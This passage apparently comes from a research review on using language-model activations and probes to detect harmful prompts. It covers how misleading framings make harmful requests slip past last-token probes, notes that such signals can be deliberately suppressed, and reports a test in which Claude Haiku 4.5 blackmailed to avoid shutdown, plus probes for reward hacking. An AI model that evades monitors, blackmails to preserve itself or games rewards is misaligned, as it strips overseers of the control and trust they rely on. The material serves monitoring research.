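Llorente-Saguer made the most direct comparison. He tested three versions of one small model from each of four families: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" copy of the instruction-tuned model, with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Base models have no chat template, so he gave all 12 models the bare prompts and took the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens.

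For each model, he fitted a direction $w$ of length one to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. He started from the mean difference and adjusted it to maximise a smooth version of AUROC:

$$\hat U(w)=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\big(w^{\top}(x_i^{+}-x_j^{-})\big).$$

Here $x_i^{+}$ and $x_j^{-}$ are the vectors of a harmful and a harmless prompt, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of each. The logistic function $\sigma$ is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores much higher than the harmless one and close to 0 when it scores much lower. Replacing $\sigma$ with a step function would give the ordinary AUROC.

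The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. Across the 12 models, the adjusted direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean TPR of 0.797 at 1% FPR. The unadjusted mean difference had a similar AUROC (0.975) but a lower TPR (0.706). Each cell below gives the adjusted direction's AUROC, then its TPR at 1% FPR.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 / 0.836 | 0.988 / 0.834 | 0.981 / 0.718 |
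| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 / 0.840 | 0.979 / 0.794 | 0.974 / 0.754 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.980 / 0.819 | 0.988 / 0.857 | 0.991 / 0.894 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.970 / 0.713 | 0.981 / 0.766 | 0.980 / 0.742 |
| Mean | 0.981 / 0.802 | 0.984 / 0.813 | 0.982 / 0.777 |

On average, the instruction-tuned models caught about one more harmful prompt per hundred than the base models. They did better in two families, worse in one and about the same in the fourth. A difference this small could easily be chance, because each threshold depends on only seven or eight prompts, which is 1% of the 750 harmless ones. The result does show that a model's hidden states can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without safety training.

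The abliterated models did nearly as well as the instruction-tuned models, so the score cannot depend mainly on the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer reports an AUROC difference of no more than 0.003, although his results for individual models show differences of up to 0.007, which is still small. However, he tested the abliterated models only on bare prompts, and a score read at the end of the chat template could depend more on refusal.

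Despite the high averages, the mean TPR was also lower on unfamiliar prompts. Measured against ordinary Alpaca instructions, it was 0.867 for prompts from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful examples for fitting, but 0.596 for HarmBench and 0.650 for JailbreakBench, neither of which was used for fitting. Even a random direction had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74 when Llorente-Saguer chose the sign that worked better on the test data. The harmful and harmless prompts therefore differ in many ways, perhaps including length and style, and some of those differences may have raised the scores of both base and aligned models.

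Two dedicated safety classifiers, WildGuard (TPR 0.996) and Llama Guard 3 (TPR 0.932), did better than the probes on the same test set. A third, ShieldGemma, reached only 0.304 despite having 9 billion parameters.

### Larger models and the choice of layer

Llorente-Saguer also tested larger Qwen3.5 models, this time with the plain mean difference. He read both versions of each model at the layer that had worked best for the base version.

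| Qwen3.5 size | TPR at 1% FPR, base | TPR at 1% FPR, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.818 | 0.821 |
| 2B | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| 4B | 0.716 | 0.907 |
| 9B | 0.858 | 0.893 |

The instruction-tuned version outperformed the base version at every size, even though the choice of layer favoured the base version. The difference was negligible at 0.8B and largest at 4B, so it does not grow steadily with size. This is the best evidence in these data that alignment makes harmful requests easier to detect, but it comes from a single model family.

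For the smallest of these models, the comparison depended on the choice of layer. On the validation prompts, layer 10 worked best for the base version and layer 22 for the instruction-tuned one. With each version at its own layer, the mean difference had a TPR of 0.833 in the base model and 0.642 in the instruction-tuned one. With both at layer 10, the base model's lead disappeared. Choosing a layer separately for each model is normally fairer, but 50 harmful and 50 harmless validation prompts can be too few to distinguish between layers that all work almost perfectly.

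In all three versions of Qwen2.5, the AUROC of the linear scores fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. A score based on the angle between each prompt's vector and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 in those layers. The angle doesn't depend on the vectors' length, so variation in length may have lowered the AUROC of the linear scores.

### Reusing a base model's direction

A base model and its instruction-tuned version can contain the same information along different directions. To test whether they do, Llorente-Saguer used the mean-difference direction from each base model, unchanged, to score prompts with the instruction-tuned model. The cells again give AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR, with every score taken at the base model's layer.

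| Family | Angle between the directions | Instruction-tuned model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 / 0.643 | 0.973 / 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 / 0.821 | 0.988 / 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 / 0.827 | 0.978 / 0.754 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 / 0.751 | 0.922 / 0.175 |

In three families, the borrowed direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.010, though it lowered Llama-3.2's TPR by seven points. In the larger Qwen3.5 models, the angle stayed between 16° and 18°, and AUROC fell by at most 0.008.

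Transfer worked much less well for Gemma-3. The base model's direction still had a high AUROC of 0.922 on the instruction-tuned model, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.751 to 0.175. In a collection where 1% of the texts are harmful, this would reduce precision at that threshold from 43% to 15%. The instruction-tuned model's direction performed similarly poorly on the base model, with a TPR of 0.179.

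Both versions of Gemma-3 still contained the information, since each had an AUROC of at least 0.969 with its own direction. The two directions were also related, since unrelated directions would be close to 90° apart. (The 73° between pooling rules, described earlier, is a separate measurement.) Llorente-Saguer could not explain what makes Gemma-3 different.

Removing refusal had much less effect than alignment did. The direction from the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 had a TPR of 0.691 on the abliterated version, close to the 0.712 from that version's own direction.

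A developer who moves from a base model to its aligned version should therefore refit the direction on the same labelled texts. Refitting needs little labelled data, because the mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. Once the hidden states are available, fitting the direction takes less than a millisecond.

### Base-model probes and refused answers

Shrivastava and Holtzman found that other kinds of probe can also keep working after alignment. They studied questions with numerical answers that aligned models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Their labels were the numbers models gave in response to prompts known to get around refusals. These numbers need not be accurate, because the experiment tests only whether hidden states predict a model's own answers.

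The researchers tested two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B, each in a base and an aligned version. The base models do not refuse, so the researchers could question them directly. To get the hidden states, they gave each model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. They then fitted a linear regression, with a penalty on large weights, to the hidden states at the last token.

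They then applied each base model's probe to the aligned model's hidden states and compared its predictions with the aligned model's answers. For many attributes, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the aligned model, and it worked best for countries. For comparison, the predictions of probes trained on the larger aligned Gemma model correlated with its answers at around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the evaluation data.

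Transfer was often poor for political figures and invented names. In many of these cases, the aligned model's own probe did poorly too, so the cause may have been the lack of a stable linear pattern to transfer rather than alignment moving the information. Transfer was also less reliable for one of the two kinds of prompt used to get the aligned models' answers.

The experiment is further evidence that alignment can leave a direction in place while changing what a model will write. But the probes predict what a model associates with a name. Recognising harmful text is a different task, so a good result here does not show that a base model's direction would rank harmful documents well.

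### Transfer between model families

A base model and its aligned version start from the same weights, so it makes sense to try one model's direction directly on the other. Models from different families have unrelated coordinates, and a direction has to be translated first. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, did this for six chat models from four families. They ran 600 neutral sentences through two models, centred the hidden states, and found the rotation $R$ that best matched one set to the other:

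$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\sum_i\lVert R\,a_i-b_i\rVert^2, \qquad w_B=R\,w_A.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' states for sentence $i$, and $w_A$ is the direction to be moved. A slightly different form of the method handles models whose vectors differ in length. The sentences need no labels.

The table compares mean-difference directions before and after the move. In XSTest, the probe must distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. In the sycophancy test, the label indicates whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

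| Task | AUROC, model's own direction | AUROC, transferred direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| True and false statements (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The transferred direction's loss was small when the label depended only on the text, such as whether a prompt is unsafe. Two models may react differently to the same pressure from a user, and on the sycophancy prompts that tested this in both models, almost all of the loss came from disagreement between the models' labels. Base and aligned models can likewise share a label for whether a text requests malware, but whether the model would refuse the text needs a separate label for each model.

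The mean difference also transferred better than logistic regression on most tasks. At a threshold that flagged 5% of XSTest's safe prompts, the transferred mean difference flagged 81.1% of the unsafe ones, compared with 50.7% for logistic regression and 86.0% for the target model's own mean difference. More flexible maps matched the neutral sentences more closely than the rotation did but transferred the directions less accurately. According to Alpman and Altun, those maps shrink directions that matter little for neutral text but can matter for the task.

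A rotation fitted on neutral text might also fix the failed transfer in Gemma-3. But all six models in this study were chat models, so the study does not show whether the method works between a base model and its aligned version.

### New directions and traces of earlier training

Alignment can add to a model's hidden states as well as preserve what is there. To look for additions, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through aligned models and their base versions. They searched for directions along which the aligned model's states vary much more than the base model's:

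$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}v^{\top}\big(\Sigma_{\text{aligned}}-\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}}\big)v.$$

The $\Sigma$ matrices are the covariances of the two sets of states, and $\alpha$, set to 100, heavily penalises directions in which the base model varies. The search does not use the harm labels. With 1,000 prompts and vectors of several thousand numbers, there will always be some directions in which the base model barely varies, so the test on other prompts is important.

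On held-out prompts, harmful and harmless requests were 2.7 to 3.2 standard deviations apart in the four main aligned models. If the scores were normally distributed, this would correspond to an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Alignment therefore seems to create or strengthen directions that separate the two kinds of request. This is compatible with Llorente-Saguer's finding that base models also separate them, since base models can do so along other directions. Lee and colleagues chose their directions to suit the aligned models, so their figures do not show whether the base or aligned version would be better for a search.

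In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied what remains of earlier training after alignment. They trained one copy of a Qwen1.5 model on 1,000 examples of harmful answers, then trained both that copy and a second one to refuse harmful requests, using the same 1,000 safety examples for each. After safety training, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests on average, so they were hard to distinguish by their behaviour.

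The researchers then looked at which words could be read from the hidden states while each copy answered. For layer $\ell$, they computed word scores as

$$U^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}\big(J_\ell\, r^{\ell}\big),$$

where $J_\ell$ is a matrix that estimates how a change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, norm is the model's last rescaling step, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. They kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens at four points in each answer. Another language model, which did not know which copy the tokens came from, counted those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. In one case, the word "phishing" appeared in these lists while the model was refusing the request.

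The copy with harmful training had more such words on average in all three model sizes. The gap was near zero at the first layer and largest in the middle and later layers. The second column below averages three training runs over layers from 45% to 90% of the model's depth. The other columns come from one run per size and show how the gap changes with the reading method.

| Model size | Extra hazardous words per list of 20 | One run, same method | One run, without $J_\ell$ | One run, $J_\ell$ from the original model |
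|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.111 | −0.006 | 0.136 |
| 4B | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0.052 | 0.302 |
| 7B | 0.07 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.242 |

These differences are small, about one extra hazardous word in every 9 to 15 lists. At a single layer of the 4B model, the gap reached 0.255, or one word in four lists. The gap also varied by subject. It was 0.193 for violence and physical harm in the 4B model and −0.093 for hate and harassment in the 7B model, where the copy without harmful training had more hazardous words. Without $J_\ell$, the overall gap in the smallest model disappeared, so the size of the gap depends partly on the measuring tool. Each copy also read its own answer, so differences in wording may have contributed.

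Results from further training support the idea that the two copies differ internally. After training on 200 new harmful examples, the 4B copy with the harmful history complied with 44.8% of harmful requests, and the other copy complied with 32.9%. After 800 examples, their rates were nearly equal.

Both copies are aligned models, so this experiment does not compare a base model with an aligned one. A higher count of hazardous words also does not make a model better at ranking documents, because raising every document's score equally leaves the order the same. The finding matters for search because two models with the same refusal rate may have different hidden states. A study that compares a base model with an aligned one therefore describes the effect of one particular training history.

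### A reading position that base models lack

The best reading position found for harmful requests is the last token of an aligned model's chat template. The model's base version has no real equivalent of this position because it has not learned to answer or refuse after the template.

Llorente-Saguer's averages show how much this can distort a comparison. The instruction-tuned models had a TPR at 1% FPR of 0.908 at the end of the template. The base models had 0.802 with the maximum over a bare prompt. The instruction-tuned models had 0.813 when he read them in that same way, so the total gap splits into two parts:

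$$0.908-0.802=\underbrace{(0.908-0.813)}_{\text{reading method: }0.095}+\underbrace{(0.813-0.802)}_{\text{alignment: }0.011}.$$

About nine tenths of the apparent advantage of alignment comes from the change in reading method, which includes the template and the switch from the maximum to the last token. With last-token readings in both cases, the template raised the TPR by 14 points in Qwen2.5 and by 30 in Qwen3.5.

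An aligned model's template is a confound when a researcher wants to know what alignment does to hidden states, but it is an advantage for a developer who only wants the best search and can choose an aligned model to get it. A study should therefore report results for the aligned model both with and without its template.

The prompt format can change other measurements too. For the aligned Mistral-7B-v0.3, Lee and colleagues report a peak separation of 2.7 standard deviations with bare prompts and 6.2 in the chat template. For Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral, the separation was 3.7 with bare prompts and only 2.5 in the template. These figures come from separate analyses, and Lee and colleagues recommend comparing their scores only between models read in the same way.

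Within the template, the separation also depends on which token is read. In the aligned Llama-3.1-8B, it was 7.3 at the final token, 2.9 for the average over tokens and 0.2 at the first token. The first-token value is low because causal attention prevents that token from attending to the text after it.

### Prompts that both kinds of model can read

A prompt in ordinary text avoids part of this problem. PromptEOL's template only requires the model to predict a plausible next word, which a base model can do. OPT-6.7B, which showed the large gains described earlier, is a base model, so prompt-based embeddings do not require alignment.

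There is very little like-for-like evidence on whether alignment makes hidden states better for retrieval. Zhuang and colleagues ran their main PromptReps tests only on instruction-tuned models. Their prompt would also make a comparison with base models hard to interpret, because it uses chat markers and supplies the start of the assistant's reply. Aligned models are trained on this format, so they could do better for that reason alone. The tests also did not involve harmful text.

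Comparing results from different papers does not isolate the effect of alignment. For example, Mistral-7B did well with PromptEOL on sentence similarity, while Mistral-7B-Instruct did badly with PromptReps on passage search, but the prompt and the task changed along with the model.

A fair test would give the base and aligned versions of a model the same documents, once as bare text and once inside the same plain-text question, such as whether the document asks for help with a crime. It would fit a new direction for each combination of model and format, then count the harmful requests among the top k documents. If the question raised this count more for the aligned model than for the base model, the chat template could not explain the difference, because neither model's input would include one.

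## What activations do not reveal about safety-relevant content

A high precision at k shows that a score finds the labelled texts in one collection, but not which property of those texts the score depends on. If every poison request in a collection begins with "How do I", a score that detects that phrase will look like a score that detects poison requests until someone tests it on a different collection.

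### Surface cues in safety datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones using the last token's state at the final layer of seven aligned models. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but it fell sharply on other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models, with Alpaca supplying the harmless training prompts.

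| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
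| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

One of the Gemma probes classified every HarmBench prompt as harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt but keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites from AdvBench and HarmBench into other sentence forms, the probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The probes also reacted to single words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The researchers conclude that the probes had mainly learned typical phrasing and trigger words.

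The paraphrasing result is weaker than it looks because probes of this kind labeled most unfamiliar harmful prompts harmless. A paraphrase might therefore get the right label just for being unfamiliar. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would have shown whether the probe was responding to content or to unfamiliarity.

Accuracy also depends on a fixed threshold. If every score in a new dataset is lower by the same amount, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to zero even though the ranking doesn't change. Llorente-Saguer's directions, with thresholds set on the test data, still detected 60% of HarmBench prompts. But he also pooled the tokens differently, so the threshold is only one possible reason for the gap.

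The choice of threshold does not explain the false alarms on bread and Python processes, and such false alarms would lower the precision of a search. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless texts with alarming vocabulary. If a probe flags 60% of those harmless texts, it produces 12,000 false hits. Precision is then at most 45%, even if the probe catches every harmful request and makes no other mistakes.

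Changing the model or the layer did not help much. The next table compares base and aligned versions, with probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and tested on AdvBench.

| Model | Accuracy on AdvBench, base | Accuracy on AdvBench, aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

The paper describes the aligned models as marginally better, but these figures show that only for Gemma. States from the first layer, where tokens have exchanged little information, gave 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. On AdvBench, first-layer states did worse than last-layer states in all three models.

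The models did much better than the probes. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of them answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. A model computes its answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, so that state must contain the judgement in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This favours reading the hidden state at the end of a judgement prompt over reading it at the end of the text. But the reported direct-question tests do not include the bread-type rewrites or XSTest, so the models' answers may depend on some of the same cues as the probes do.

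### Control tasks and word baselines

A probe can score well without finding anything useful, either by memorising its training examples or by relying on a surface cue. Memorising is easy in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear boundary in $d$ dimensions can split $d+1$ points in every possible way, unless the points lie in a special arrangement. A linear probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors can therefore fit 200 training prompts perfectly even if their labels are random.

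Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure how far a probe can get by memorising. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the label from the word's hidden state. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed on new sentences only by remembering which word had which label. The gap between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

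$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

For a last-token search, the developer could create a control task by giving each text a random label that depends only on its final word. If a probe scored 95% on harmfulness and 55% on the control task, memorising final words could explain little of its success. If it scored 93% on the control task, the 95% would be much weaker evidence that the probe detects harmfulness.

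A control task does not detect surface cues. If the harmful prompts in a dataset really do use different phrases, the probe has found a genuine pattern in the data, though not the one the developer wanted. The test for this is a baseline that has access only to words. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which scores a text by

$$s(x)=\sum_{w} n_w(x)\,\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{harmful})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})},$$

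where $n_w(x)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text, and the probabilities come from counts in the training data. In some versions, $w$ was a run of two or three words. The baseline's accuracy on familiar datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%, so a probe's 98% on the same data is little evidence that it detects harmfulness.

The paper compares word counts and hidden states only on familiar datasets. A developer also needs to know which loses more precision on a new source, and can find out by ranking the same unfamiliar texts with both methods and comparing P@k. If the probe's P@k is only a point or two higher, word counts are the better choice because they don't require a language model.

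There is some evidence that a model's internal signals carry information beyond vocabulary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual MLP neurons in open models without labelled examples, based on the passages that activated them most and their contribution to the output. At detecting harmful text, these neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. A search that starts from a written description could use neurons in the same way.

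### Similarity to safe examples

Safe texts are easier to collect than harmful ones, so a developer might average the vectors of known safe responses and treat the responses least similar to that average as suspicious. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, shows why this can fail, and even reverse the ranking. Let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average vectors of safe and unsafe responses, after scaling each response's vector to length one. The average safe response then outscores the average unsafe one by

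$$\Delta=\frac{\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2-\mu_u^{\top}\mu_s}{\lVert\mu_s\rVert},$$

which can be negative. With $\mu_s=(0.8,\,0.1)$ and $\mu_u=(0.9,\,-0.1)$, safe responses score 0.81 on average and unsafe ones 0.88, so the unsafe responses are more "similar to safe". Safe examples alone cannot reveal the problem because $\Delta$ depends on $\mu_u$. The difference $\mu_s-\mu_u$ always gives safe responses the higher average.

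Kadadekar tested both scores on three sets of responses, using two sentence-embedding models and the averaged final-layer states of two Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The table shows the AUROC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, with ranges across the four models.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the safe average | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
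| Length of the response | 0.529 | 0.595 | 0.554 |
| Twelve features of style and length | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.588–0.622 | 0.668–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Similarity to the safe average did worse than the style features on every dataset, and on two of them it also did worse than length alone. DataShield had a similar problem when it used only closeness to unsafe answers.

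These AUROCs are much lower than those for harmful prompts, largely because the test is harder. In most collections, unsafe responses tend to follow harmful prompts, so a score that detects only the prompt's subject can seem to measure the safety of the response. To prevent this, Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A classifier given only the prompts did well on the full collections but fell to near chance on the matched ones. Aegis had no such matching, and its labels came from a jury of language models, so its higher figures for the difference score may partly reflect the prompts.

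Subtracting the average of an unlabelled collection requires no unsafe labels, but it works poorly when unsafe texts are rare. The result points along the difference between the two classes, as with the centring described earlier, but here its length is proportional to the share of unsafe texts. With 5% unsafe texts, only a twentieth of the difference remains, and sampling errors can easily be larger than that. In the experiments, an unlabelled reference with 5% unsafe responses recovered little of the ranking, while 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses recovered most of it. Centring an average of harmful examples instead would keep 99% of the difference at a 1% base rate, so it makes sense to spend much of a small labelling budget on harmful texts.

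Even with a proper reference, the scores did poorly at separating safe from unsafe responses in matched sets. With one sentence-embedding model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a threshold meant to accept 5% of unsafe responses accepted only 17% of safe ones using the difference score, and 6% using similarity to the safe average.

### Requests in misleading framing

A last-token probe can also miss a harmful request because the surrounding words change the final state. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final prompt token of three aligned models, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested the probes on one set of harmful requests, first plain and then inside misleading framings that people use to get around safety training.

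| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests in misleading framing | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The same probes caught at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar datasets don't explain the drop. This result is much better than the one in *False Sense of Security* and shows how much transfer depends on the training data and on how the probe reads the model. A lower threshold would catch more framed requests but also flag more of the safe XSTest prompts.

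The probes use only the hidden state's projection onto 64 directions. The average difference between the framed requests they missed and harmless training prompts kept 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length in that projection. A random direction in the 4,096-dimensional hidden state would keep about 1.6% (64/4,096). The missed requests therefore differed from harmless prompts mostly along directions that the probes did not use. Widening the projection to 1,024 directions raised the catch rate from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo.

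Doda then applied the unchanged probes to every token. In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request inside the framing, and the probe gave a high score there every time. But scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token flagged every safe XSTest prompt as well as every framed request. In Llama, the safe prompts averaged 0.998 at their highest-scoring token and 0.229 at their last. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has represented a harmful request at that point. As in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the probe was trained on final tokens, whose states differ from those of earlier tokens.

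A model of the whole token sequence did better. Doda reduced each token's state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. (The "hidden" in the name has nothing to do with a language model's hidden states.) Such a model treats a sequence as moving between phases, here two, each with its own typical range of values and its own chance of giving way to the other. The score is

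$$s(z_{1:T})=\frac{1}{T}\big[\log p_{\text{harmful}}(z_{1:T})-\log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\big],$$

where $z_{1:T}$ are the reduced states of the user's text. Dividing by $T$ keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. The threshold came from the plain training prompts only.

| Model | Framed requests caught | Earlier misses recovered | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
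|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more framed requests and raised fewer false alarms than the last-token probe in all three language models. It would also be practical for search, because storing 64 numbers per token for a million 70-token documents would take about 9 gigabytes, roughly as much as storing one full hidden state per document.

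However, the safe prompts in these tests had no misleading framing, so the sequence model may partly detect the framing instead of the request inside it. Harmless requests in the same framings would test this. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis of last-token probes, not a finished detector, and leaves length-controlled tests to future work. The remaining false alarms also make precision low when targets are rare. If 1% of a collection were framed requests and the rest resembled XSTest, precision would be 6% to 14% at these rates.

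### Content, intent and use

Safety labels often mix three things: what a text contains, what its writer wants, and what someone does with it. A novelist, a worried parent and a would-be poisoner can all ask which garden plants are deadly. If they type the same words, the model computes exactly the same hidden states, and no probe, layer or reading position can tell the three apart. For a search that targets harmful intent, the expected precision is the average probability of such intent among the top k texts:

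$$\mathbb{E}[P@k]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{harmful intent}\mid x_i).$$

If 2% of the people who ask about deadly plants mean harm, a list of such questions will have a precision of about 2% for harmful intent, however good the model is. Earlier messages in a conversation can raise this precision, because they may reveal a motive and the hidden state at a later token can reflect them. How a text is used depends on events after it was written, which no hidden state can contain. A document's content also doesn't settle how training on it would affect a model, since training on harmless-looking examples has weakened safety.

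A leaflet that warns about a poison and a post that recommends it share a subject and most of their vocabulary, so their vectors may be close together. In Wang and colleagues' plots of hidden states, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into the same cluster. But the plots show only the main directions of variation, and a probe can also use the rest. Alpman and Altun's mean-difference directions separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly when fitted for that task. A developer who wants to exclude warnings should therefore include them among the harmless training examples, or ask in the prompt whether the text encourages the act.

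When the search covers a model's own outputs, another limit is that a concept readable from the hidden states may not affect what the model does. In DangerLens, the word "phishing" was readable while the model was refusing a request. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work at Anthropic that tests this directly. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two internal features, or recurring patterns of activation, that both responded to the word "green" and favoured green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect because it mainly served to write colour codes. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

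The same thing happened with features related to desperation. In a test scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, strengthening one of these features made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. Judging by the later features they connected to, the others concerned talking about desperation rather than acting on it.

Goel and colleagues also asked a language model to guess which of several similar features would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the passages that activated each feature most, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature made more likely and its later connections. These errors matter to a developer who wants to find the moments when desperation changes a model's behaviour, but not to one searching for texts about desperation,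 who could use any of the features.

People can also suppress such signals deliberately, so a low score does not prove that a text or a model is harmless.

### Probes as a first filter

The best argument for probes is that they need little compute. Once a model has processed a text, a linear probe needs only about 4,096 multiplications to score it. A monitor on a running model can use the hidden states the model has already computed, but a search through stored documents must first run a model over all of them.

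Goodfire relies on this advantage to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses a mean-difference direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. The company, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that other language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. High precision is easy to achieve at such rates, and the same probes would be much less precise where cheating is rare.

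To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another described an image program that hid information in its output. Both fit the concept, but they only describe cheating, so a search with this direction could rank an article about reward hacking next to a transcript of it.

False positives like this are acceptable in a first filter because a stronger model can remove them. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 10,000 harmful ones, and a probe catches 95% of those and flags 10% of the rest. The stronger model then has to read 108,500 documents, about a ninth of the collection. It can discard most of the 99,000 false hits, but it cannot recover harmful documents that the probe missed. If the harmful documents used misleading framing and the probe caught only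 64% of them, 3,600 would be lost before the second stage. The system whose probes Doda studied has this weakness, since its second stage runs only when the last-token probe fires. Reading a random sample of the unflagged documents gives an estimate of the loss, but the sample has to be large when harmful documents are rare.

### Translating activations into words

A probe tests for one property, which the developer must choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model that can answer many different questions about another model's hidden states. Its developers insert a hidden state into the oracle's early layers, in place of an ordinary token, and train the oracle to answer questions about it in plain language. The training tasks include answering questions about the instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the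 token that the hidden state came from. The developers also tested whether oracles could find secrets or faults that fine-tuning had put into a model. In three of four tests, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even though their training included no activations from the fine-tuned models.

An oracle's fluency also makes its answers hard to trust. It may infer something that the original model never did, such as a user's nationality from several scattered clues, or make up a plausible answer. It generates its answer token by token, which takes far more computation than a probe's weighted sum. A developer ranking a million documents has little reason to use an oracle, because they can ask a language model about the documents directly. An oracle might be more useful for explaining a probe. Developers have already used oracles to describe the difference between two models' activations,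 and the mean-difference direction used in a search is a similar kind of vector.

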